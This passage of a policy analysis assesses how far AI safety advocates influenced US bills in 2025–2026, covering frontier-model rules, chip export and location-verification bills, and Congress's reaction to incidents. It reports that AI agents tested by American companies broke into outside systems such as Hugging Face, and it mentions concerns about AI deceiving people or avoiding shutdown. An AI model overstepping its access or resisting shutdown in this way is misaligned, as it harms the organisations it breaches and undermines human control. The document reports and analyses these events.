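Encode and another safety group, the Secure AI Project, officially sponsored SB 53, so advocates plausibly influenced its wording. But California's legislators also credited a working group that the governor had set up. Suppose California would have passed a similar law 60% of the time without the advocates, and that federal drafters would always include public frameworks if they had a state law to copy, but only half the time if they didn't. The chance that the FRONTIER Act would include frameworks is then 100% with the advocates and 80% without them (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). On these invented figures, the advocates added 20 percentage points to the chance that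 one provision would appear in a bill that hadn't passed.

The gain from enacting that provision would also be small. Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the large developers that the federal bill targets have already had to publish frameworks and follow them. The federal bill's new requirements are annual audits, licensed assessors and emergency orders, none of which come from California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Illinois requires outside audits and that an early version of a Virginia bill had a similar licensing system for assessors. Virginia's legislators enacted only a study of the idea.

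A shared idea is much weaker evidence of influence than matching text. Two people can reach the same idea separately, and an idea as general as government testing has many supporters, so a shared idea should barely change an estimate of the advocates' influence. A coincidence should not change it. A shared idea is still a reason to look for drafts, emails or meetings. So is a lack of matching text, because text-matching software will miss a proposal that an aide has rewritten in new words.

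### Common templates and company policies

Even a long phrase shared by two bills doesn't show that one copied the other, because both may have taken it from an earlier source. SB 53, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act all cover models trained with a "quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", a phrase from Biden's executive order of October 2023. Someone who compared only the three texts might wrongly conclude that Hawley and Blumenthal had copied California or that Obernolte and Trahan had copied the senators. Legislators in both parties kept using the order's definition after Trump revoked the order.

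A provision's source can also be a company. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators say that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice". Anthropic published one of the first in September 2023, with advice from ARC Evals, a safety-testing nonprofit now called METR. Safety researchers may therefore have influenced the FRONTIER Act partly through a nonprofit's advice on a company's voluntary policy, which then shaped California law and finally the federal bill. Text-reuse analysis can document only the last step, because the others didn't involve copying long passages, so it would credit the idea to California.

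## Separating safety advocates from China hawks in the chip security bills

In early December 2026, the AI measures closest to becoming federal law concerned chips rather than models. Congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Both safety advocates and China hawks had campaigned for restrictions on chip sales, so either group could claim credit. The hawks were probably strong enough to win them alone, but safety-minded researchers had worked on one of the main ideas before any of these bills existed.

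### What the bills would do

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a Commerce Department licence to sell their most advanced AI chips to China. The department can relax that rule without asking Congress. Most of the bills below would write limits into law.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main effect | Position on 3 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIN AI Act | Banks | American buyers get priority over Chinese ones | Dropped from the defence bill in late 2025 |
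| AI OVERWATCH Act | Banks and Warren in the Senate | No sales of the most advanced chips to China | Cleared for the fiscal 2027 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Cotton in the Senate, Huizenga and Foster in the House | Exporters can check where chips end up | Cleared for the fiscal 2027 defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Ricketts in the Senate | Allies limit sales of chip-making equipment to China | Cleared for the fiscal 2027 defence bill |
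| Remote Access Security Act | House bill | Commerce can require licences for using chips over the internet | Passed by the House |

The AI OVERWATCH Act changed the most. As introduced, it would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain sales, and allowed Congress to block a licence with a joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would normally have needed two-thirds of each chamber to stop a sale the president wanted.

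By November the bill had become a ban covering chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, but Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months, which would take it to mid-2028 if Trump signed it in December 2026. Nvidia's H200, which the administration has allowed approved Chinese customers to buy, is a generation older than Blackwell. Trump had repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwells, so the ban would mainly prevent him from changing his mind.

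The MATCH Act applies to chipmaking machines, which come largely from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments. If the allies' controls fell short, the United States would extend its restrictions to foreign companies. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines already in China with a requirement that companies get American permission.

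The Remote Access Security Act covers Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. The Commerce Department partly addressed this in November 2026 by requiring licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply Chinese firms. The AI OVERWATCH Act also has a section on remote access.

### How location verification works

The Chip Security Act is the only one of the five that depends on a new technical mechanism. The text from Bill Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips, using any feasible and appropriate technique. Exporters would also have to report credible signs of chip diversion.

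GPS is a poor choice for this job, because its signals are weak inside data centres and a smuggler can fake them with equipment costing about $200. Researchers prefer to measure delay:

1. Somebody places "landmark" servers at known locations, for example in data centres in countries that buy many chips.
2. A landmark sends the chip a short message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that proves its identity.
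3. The landmark times the round trip, repeats the measurement about 20 times and keeps the shortest time.
4. Software converts that time into a maximum distance, because no signal travels faster than light.
5. Results from several landmarks narrow down the area where the chip could be.

Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server there gets a reply from it in 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the signal covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, and the chip must be within 400 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a round trip from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't easily speed it up, so one slow reply proves little, though repeated slow replies would justify an inspection.

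The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* warns that a determined attacker could make a distant chip seem closer by leasing unused fibre, which carries signals faster than the congested public internet. Location verification also can't catch a Chinese firm that rents chips in a permitted country.

The institute first estimated that a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a later estimate from the institute of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Both estimates are small compared with the $5 billion to $7 billion of chips that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says smugglers diverted to China in 2024.

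### Where the ideas came from

The institute's paper, by Brass and Aarne, dates from 2024, a year before the Chip Security Act. It builds on two 2023 papers, by Shavit and by Baker, that proposed a central registry of AI chips. Shavit was interested in monitoring large training runs, and Baker in lessons from nuclear arms control for AI treaties. Malo Bourgon's request to senators in December 2023 included a similar registry. So safety-minded analysts were thinking about tracking chips at least two years before members of Congress introduced the bill.

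Their work overlapped with that of security analysts. An unsigned proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites two reports from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. Aarne co-wrote the first, from January 2024, on controls built into chips. The second, from December 2024, is a primer on securing the chip supply chain. A congressional aide could have picked up the idea from either group, or from one person who worked in both.

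Hawks were attaching export controls to defence bills long before any safety group existed to lobby for them. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress used that year's defence bill to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. A former congressman who voted for the measure now thinks it was a mistake, because foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he opposes all three chip bills on the same grounds.

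### Who backed the bills and who opposed them

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members introduced it in the House that month. *Huizenga, Foster, Moolenaar, and Krishnamoorthi Introduce the Chip Security Act*, a press release from Representative Bill Huizenga's office, gives smuggling, the Chinese military and American technological advantage as reasons for the bill. It doesn't mention loss of control or catastrophic accidents, and it cites a House China committee report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek but no outside group's research.

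Two of those eight members have also worked on frontier AI. Ted Lieu later co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, and Raja Krishnamoorthi announced his AGI Safety Act a month after the chip bill appeared. Both men may have had safety reasons for supporting the chip bill and left them out of the release.

The known outside contributions to the bills' wording came from the White House. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said officials had added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) also reports that the administration gave technical feedback on the MATCH Act without endorsing it.

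Endorsements came from several camps:

- **China hawks.** FDD Action, which lobbies for a hard line on foreign adversaries, asked House committee members to vote yes on the Chip Security Act in March 2026. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the contest with China an "AI arms race".
- **Conservative groups.** Heritage Action and American Compass supported the three bills.
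- **AI companies.** Anthropic publicly backed all three and left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, over the council's opposition, according to Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*. OpenAI reportedly told lawmakers in private that it supported tighter controls.
- **Safety advocates.** The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm endorsed the Chip Security Act. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the White House to stop exporting advanced chips to China, according to RTVI's *Эксперты призвали США запретить экспорт ИИ-чипов в Китай*, a Russian-language news report.

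Both safety groups made the hawks' argument. The Center for AI Safety's group wrote about Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs, and the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation was about Chinese firms copying American models. This was a sensible way to persuade Republicans, but it makes their influence harder to trace, because a member who repeated the groups' points would sound like one who had listened only to FDD Action.

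In its endorsement, the Center for AI Safety group also calls Krishnamoorthi the "former" senior Democrat on the China committee. He still held that post when the bill was introduced, so the endorsement came later and can't be evidence that the group helped write the text.

The opposition was better funded. The Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another trade group, objected to the tracking rule in July 2025. At the 3 December hearing, Senator Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists against his GAIN AI Act. That figure comes from Nvidia's opponent on the bill, and quarterly lobbying reports, which list the bills each organisation worked on, would be a better source. They would also show when the safety groups started lobbying, but not who wrote a particular clause.

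### From the GAIN AI Act to the December deal

Banks tried to put the GAIN AI Act into the defence bill in 2025. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the act, the White House supported the company, and negotiators took the act out. Huizenga also drafted an amendment that year, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), to add the Chip Security Act to the House version. In December the administration approved H200 sales to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

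Congress's reaction was unusually bipartisan. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2, and it later approved the other two bills. But the full House left comparable restrictions out of the defence bill it passed on 22 July by 219 to 206 (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The Senate's own version had stalled eight days earlier, when senators failed to start debate on it.

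By 8 September all three bills were in the Senate managers' package, a set of amendments that the senators in charge of a bill agree to add as a group. The White House had given technical help. Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival, were lobbying the administration that month to remove or weaken the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

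Then Nvidia lost much of its credibility in Washington. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denies the allegation. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer already under investigation over suspected smuggling. Jensen Huang admitted an affair on 8 November but said he had never believed she was a spy. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board.

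Politicians in both parties used the affair to argue for the bills. Hakeem Jeffries and Speaker Mike Johnson both supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill, and Senate leader John Thune called new limits very likely. Mast's committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then.

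Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, opened the hearing by saying that national security had been "jeopardized" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

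Shortly before the hearing, Scott became the last lawmaker to approve including the three bills in the final package, according to Eastland's unnamed sources, who were familiar with the negotiations. They expected leaders to release the text within days, and the bills had changed only minimally.

As of 4 December, the three bills were likely to become law, but the House and Senate still had to pass the package and Trump had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Trump would sign almost anything in the bill because he wanted its military spending. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. He gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing, apparently before Scott's approval became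 public.

### Would the hawks have acted alone?

China hawks would almost certainly have pushed for most of these bills without safety advocates. The GAIN AI, AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts use familiar trade policy tools, such as priority for domestic buyers, bans and pressure on allies. Their sponsors had wanted to restrict China's access to chips for years, and the 42 to 2 committee vote left no shortfall in support for safety groups to make up.

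The change between 2025 and 2026 is also hard to credit to safety advocates. The scandal explains only part of the hawks' victory, because the three bills had entered the Senate package seven weeks before the story broke. The Business Times attributes the victory to the scandal, on the grounds that it made the hawks' most effective opponent an example of the problem they were warning about. The scandal probably mattered most in the final negotiations, where Nvidia had defeated the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. Nothing connects safety advocates to the scandal or to the White House's decision to help with the text.

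Safety groups may have helped keep members interested in the quieter months between the committee votes and the scandal, but chips seem to have been a lower priority for them. On 16 September, while the trade groups were trying to remove the chip bills, a coalition including the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm wrote to Senate leaders about AI legislation. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, set out three minimum requirements, none of which concerned chips: binding government standards, independent evaluation of models and freedom for states to go further.

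### Did safety advocates add a mechanism?

The Chip Security Act is the safety advocates' best claim to influence. Without the idea of location verification, a bill against smuggling might instead have paid for more inspectors or raised the penalties. Research on the technique came before the bill and let its sponsors answer the objection that tracking needs new hardware. Experts from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Future of Life Institute kept defending the technique in public after the sponsors introduced the bill.

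The shared phrase "location verification" is weaker evidence than it looks, because computer scientists were already using it in 2015, when Abdou and colleagues published a delay-based method for verifying location over the internet. The drafters could also have drawn on other sources, including the security think tank's reports and their colleague Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and may not have needed a policy paper to know that a chip can answer a signal.

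Whether the institute's staff count as safety advocates is debatable too. They wrote about smuggling, but they also suggested using chip locations to find large clusters that might be training AI models, and proposed that regulators might one day slow down or disable chips remotely. Someone concerned only about China would have little reason to look for such clusters in friendly countries. On balance the staff belong with the safety advocates, though someone using a stricter definition could leave them out.

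We can roughly estimate the research's contribution by assuming that hawks would have introduced an anti-smuggling bill anyway, and that the bill had a 95% chance of including location verification with the safety-minded research and a 70% chance without it. If the clause, once included, had an 80% chance of becoming law in either case, the research added (0.95 − 0.70) × 0.80, or 20 percentage points, to the chance of a law with that clause.

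The 70% figure is the least well supported. The contribution would be 4 points if the figure were 90% and 44 points if it were 40%. Drafts of the bill from before May 2025, or emails between the people who wrote it and the institute, would help narrow the range. Safety advocates supported the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts, but there is no known way they influenced either bill, so a contribution of one or two points seems high.

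| Bill | What safety advocates contributed | Points added to the chance of a law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip Security Act | Research on the mechanism, then endorsement | About 20, plausibly 4 to 44 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | General support for limits on chip sales | 0 to 2 |
| MATCH Act | General support for limits on China's computing power | 0 to 2 |

The version of the Chip Security Act cleared in December also reduces the value of the advocates' contribution. Eastland reports that exporters could use either location tracking or "inventory monitoring", which might mean little more than keeping good records. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some overseas customers to run software that can track the location of its processors. If Nvidia does so, part of what the law requires will happen without the law.

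### Do the bills serve safety aims?

Safety advocates have a good reason to care about chips. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a handful of companies design and make, so governments can control chips much more easily than software or ideas. If China has fewer of them, American developers could slow down without being overtaken. OpenAI makes this argument in a policy paper that Kasanmascheff describes in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, though the company would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

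Tracking could matter even more if governments ever agree to limit AI development, because they would need to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking AI chips closely, at home and abroad, and expand export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) likewise suggests that methods for checking exports could later help monitor such agreements. Companies and officials would gain practice with the technology before anyone needed it for a treaty.

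But the Chip Security Act would provide only part of that system. It covers exported chips, so it would not apply to the American data centres where companies train most frontier models. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal what it is computing. The Center for AI Safety's group reassured members of Congress that the technology needs no "kill switches", which made the bill easier to pass but left out the control over chips that some safety researchers want most.

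The hawks wanted to win the race for advanced AI, and nothing in the bills would make American companies use a longer lead to slow down. The companies might use it to train larger models instead. Chips that Nvidia can't sell to China will often go to American buyers, and the GAIN AI Act was explicitly meant to redirect them that way. For an advocate who wants all frontier development to halt, that bill could have done harm.

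Some supporters also hoped that verification would lead to more exports. *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, from Tom Cotton's office, describes it as a way to "continue to expand access to U.S. technology". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) calls it essential to spreading American AI aggressively around the world. If they are right, verification could lead to more advanced chips in more countries, though officials would know more about where the chips were.

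China may also respond by making its own chips, which American officials couldn't track at all. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Townhall attributes this growth to American controls. But Beijing was trying to become self-sufficient anyway, and China's approved H200 purchases hadn't shipped by May, so the controls can explain only part of it. The MATCH Act addresses China's chipmaking most directly, since Chinese factories need foreign machines. If Huawei catches up regardless, the United States will have lost both the sales and a way to check compliance with any future agreement.

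How much an advocate should value the bills depends largely on which danger seems worse. Someone who mainly fears a reckless Chinese developer, or a race so close that nobody dares to pause, has reason to count them as a gain, but they offer very little to someone who mainly fears losing control of an American model. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 belonged to American companies, and none of the three bills would have required those companies to test the agents, contain them or report what happened. The House's defence bill included an AI incident-reporting programme, but only for systems in the Defense Department.

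## Separating advocates from company warnings and the 2026 incidents

In January 2026, by one count, about 14 members of Congress had both taken human-level AI seriously in public and worried about its safety. In November, by a count with different rules, 162 members of the next Congress took catastrophic risk seriously. Between the two counts, AI agents from American companies broke into other organisations' computer systems, and company leaders and staff warned that AI could end in disaster. Safety advocates had been giving members the same message for years. The break-ins and company warnings probably explain most of the change, but advocates have a stronger claim to credit for the members who were already talking this way before the summer.

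### Measuring a change in vocabulary

The most direct method is to choose a few terms, such as "superintelligence" and "loss of control", and count them in bills, hearings and floor speeches for each half-year. Dividing the counts by the total number of words corrects for changes in how much members say, which can make raw totals misleading. House members gave fewer speeches on all subjects in autumn 2026 because they spent much of it campaigning. Speeches may also be getting longer because members use AI to write them. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* found that members' AI-written speeches were wordier.

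Counting members is also better than counting mentions, because Bernie Sanders alone could supply dozens of mentions. Researchers can then compare the date each member first used a term with the dates of briefings and incidents. Someone still has to read the passages, because a member who mocks superintelligence uses the same word as one who fears it. Committees often publish transcripts months after a hearing, so counts for the latest half-year will be too low at first.

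Bills are the quickest evidence to check by hand. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, introduced in September 2025, seems to have been the first frontier AI bill in Congress to propose testing models for loss of control.

The published counts rate members of Congress instead of counting words. Two volunteers posted them on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, and both used AI models for most of the reading. Zephaniah Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI* came out in January 2026, and Amram's *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* followed on 19 November.

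| | Roe, January 2026 | Amram, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members covered | The current Congress | The next Congress |
| Method | One model searched for public statements and another scored them; Roe checked some of the scores | A model graded everyone; Amram checked nearly every senator, but the House less thoroughly |
| What counted | Taking AGI seriously | Taking catastrophic risk seriously |
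| Result | About 20 members | 42 senators and 120 House members |

Roe named 21 members, but seven were only or mainly worried about losing an AI race to China, which leaves 14. Amram's total was 162, or 30% of Congress. We can't conclude concern grew twelvefold, because a member could meet Amram's standard without mentioning AGI. Many members also had little reason to comment before the summer, and Roe's model found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members. Repeating either count with the same rules and a cutoff at the end of June 2026 would show how much of the growth came before the break-ins.

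Both counts also measure only what members say. One commenter on Roe's post, who had recently started working in policy, warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

### Who was already talking this way

The break-ins can't explain anything members of Congress said before July 2026. By July 2024, Wasil and Durgin could already collect remarks by American policymakers about AGI and existential risk.

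The clearest early case is the June 2025 hearing of the House committee on China, where Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network testified beside Jack Clark of Anthropic. The hearing was titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", so a search of hearing titles would miss it. Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes an account by the analyst Peter Wildeford, according to which Raja Krishnamoorthi opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning about a "rogue AI army".

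Krishnamoorthi spoke before Beall testified, but Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, may have taken her language from Beall's testimony. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes her telling him that it "makes clear" that superintelligence is among the largest existential threats. She then asks whether any country's loss of control could produce an independent AI that everyone would have to deal with. This is the closest the record comes to showing a member taking language directly from an advocate. But Beall is a borderline case of an advocate, and Tokuda's staff may have briefed her from other sources.

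Advocates also reached members outside hearings. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute brought roughly 80 people to the Capitol to discuss AGI. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists Bill Foster and Ted Lieu as attendees. Participants discussed AI systems that might deceive people or avoid shutdown, and Lieu introduced his shutdown bill ten months later. But Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, and Lieu had already helped lead the House task force, so the meeting probably attracted members who were already worried.

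ControlAI, which wants to ban superintelligence, had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, or about one in six, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). The figure is self-reported, and offices that accept a briefing may already be interested in the issue. If ControlAI published the list of offices with briefing dates, we could check whether their members began mentioning superintelligence earlier than similar members who had no briefing.

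In April 2026, members of a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that some of their worries were about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and about fake pornography, but that the discussion also turned to existential risks.

Company leaders are the main rival explanation for these early cases, and their influence is hard to separate from the advocates'. *AI Safety Briefing*, an April 2026 handout for citizens meeting their legislators, relies heavily on quotations from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sundar Pichai. A legislator who repeated one of those quotations could have got it from the company or from a citizen using the handout.

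### What members said had moved them

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had got into outside systems.

Over the next four months, members gave these reasons for acting:

- On 23 July Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the OpenAI break-in, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).
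- In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, written before the September warnings, House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings and said the break-ins might be a "canary in the coal mine".
- On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar announced their ban on superintelligence. In Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders cites company leaders' own admissions that they are losing control.
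- On 9 September Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. They cited the Hugging Face break-in, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
- On 15 September, when Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill, they cited break-ins by "rogue AI agent swarms", Solender reported.
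- In another letter dated 15 September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to act and cited an outside review of the OpenAI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.
- On 19 November the founders of the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus cited the break-ins, and one of them, Don Beyer, also cited warnings from company leaders and researchers.

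Members mentioned the break-ins in six of the seven reasons, company warnings in two and advocacy groups in none. That doesn't prove the advocates were irrelevant, because members give reasons that will persuade their colleagues, and a break-in is more persuasive than a meeting with a campaign group.

The outside review is the best evidence of a contribution from safety researchers. METR and Redwood Research, two research nonprofits focused on dangerous AI, published it on 26 August. It gave the ten members an account that didn't depend on OpenAI's word, and they used it to argue that Congress couldn't rely on companies to report on themselves. But OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in, so members would have known about it without the review.

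The ten also called the break-ins "warning shots", a phrase safety researchers use for small accidents that reveal a larger danger. The phrase is also ordinary English, so its use is only weak evidence of advocates' influence.

### Warnings from inside the companies

The rush in Congress began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that over the next three days dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. *US lawmakers seek new AI rules* (The Indian Express) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10% within a decade.

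Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown came out on 12 September, so it can't have started the rush, but it helped keep the rush going because Altman and Musk agreed with him within hours. The next day Senator Ruben Gallego said on television that "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping". AI company employees had also warned of the dangers in a July letter, but Solender doesn't mention it in his account of the rush.

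It isn't obvious whether Coxon counts as a safety advocate or as company staff. William Saunders counted as an advocate because he had left OpenAI before he testified in 2024, and the same rule would make Coxon an advocate from the day he resigned. But members listened to Coxon because he had recently worked at Anthropic, and his post did not depend on an advocacy group.

Some Republicans suspected that Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts raising that possibility, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. If messages showed that a safety group had helped plan his announcement, the advocates would deserve much more credit for what happened in September.

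People also move between the two groups. Joe Benton, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, both left for METR and gave their own warnings that week.

The advocates could have made much more difference before July than after it, as these guesses illustrate. Suppose the break-ins and company warnings alone gave a 90% chance of a rush like September's, and the advocates' earlier work raised it to 95%, a gain of five percentage points. In 2025, before the break-ins, a member like Tokuda might have had a 30% chance of bringing up superintelligence without the advocates and a 50% chance with them, a gain of 20 points. The five-point estimate would be too low if the advocates had also made warnings like Coxon's more likely.

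### What the polls asked

Public opinion gave members another reason to speak. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". In an exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Neither question mentioned extinction or loss of control, so voters angry about electricity bills could have given the same answers as voters afraid of superintelligence.

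The AP-NORC poll also came in the same month as Coxon's post and Amodei's essay, so we can't tell from it alone whether the public was already worried. A useful poll would repeat one question about a specific duty, such as government testing before release, in the same words before and after July.

The caucus also cited polling in which 43% of voters trusted neither party to manage AI (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Either party could gain by acting, though this distrust can also make members cautious about the subject.

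### Whether proposals were ready

Kingdon's account predicts that when attention suddenly rises, members will turn to proposals that already exist. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, used the same idea on 9 September when he wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it."

Several proposals were ready when Coxon posted his warning:

- Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill was a year old.
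- The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were seven weeks old.
- The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what developers publish about their models. The ten House members wanted it to move quickly, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*.
- The House Science Committee had approved a group of bills in July. They came from the Great American AI Act, the broad June draft that Obernolte and Trahan later split into separate bills, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The FRONTIER Act, with the safety rules, was another product of that draft.

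Members wrote or announced other proposals during or after the rush, including the Stop Rogue AI Act, Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act and an outline that Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Beyer released in November. The text of the Sanders–Casar ban also came after Coxon's post, although they had announced the ban five days earlier. Thune and Klobuchar's unpublished bill only partly fits this group, since Thune had said in July that it would address catastrophic risks.

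The prediction was therefore fairly accurate. Lieu promoted his shutdown bill, Obernolte and Trahan promoted theirs, and Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote. On 11 September, a group of Democrats led by Sam Liccardo asked Johnson to keep the House in session to consider existing proposals, according to *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a CNBC story reprinted by Formosa Deportiva.

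Members also used the alarm to promote bills that had little to do with it. The ten House members' list included a bill on AI's environmental impact. This also fits Kingdon's view that people with a favourite solution look for a problem to attach it to.

This supports Kingdon more than it supports the advocates, because members and their staff wrote most of the bills that were ready. The Center for AI Policy's model law was the only complete text that safety advocates had written, and no member introduced it that autumn either. The AI Kill Switch Act was a response to the July break-in, so only the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill are evidence that preparation before the incidents helped. Advocates' best claim to influence is over parts of those bills, such as the incident-reporting wording that the FRONTIER Act shares with California's SB 1047.

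The sceptics were also partly right. They would expect an incident to lead to another hearing or a voluntary pledge, and six executives signed the White House accord on 29 September.

### Whom members consulted

According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress, as speakers. All three had long warned about catastrophic risk, so in this case a senator responded to the alarm by turning directly to safety advocates. Roll Call reported that Trahan and Sanders had spoken the day before the briefing at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington, alongside Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

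Republican leaders preferred to hear from the companies. Johnson wanted a White House meeting with AI executives and said Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to write the rules, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Safety advocates thus had the attention of other members, but the leaders who could schedule a vote were talking to the industry. Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was a partial exception. He called the warnings "scary stuff" and said he was working on a possible markup, although he doubted Coxon's independence.

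The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus could make this access more regular. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, started it with Beyer and Moran. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 other founding members. Eight of the 29 are Republicans, including Moran.

The caucus plans to endorse existing bipartisan bills, write new ones and connect congressional offices with outside experts. After a serious incident, it would bring in developers, technical experts and officials to brief members. Safety advocates could gain from this, but so could the companies, which know the most about their own incidents.

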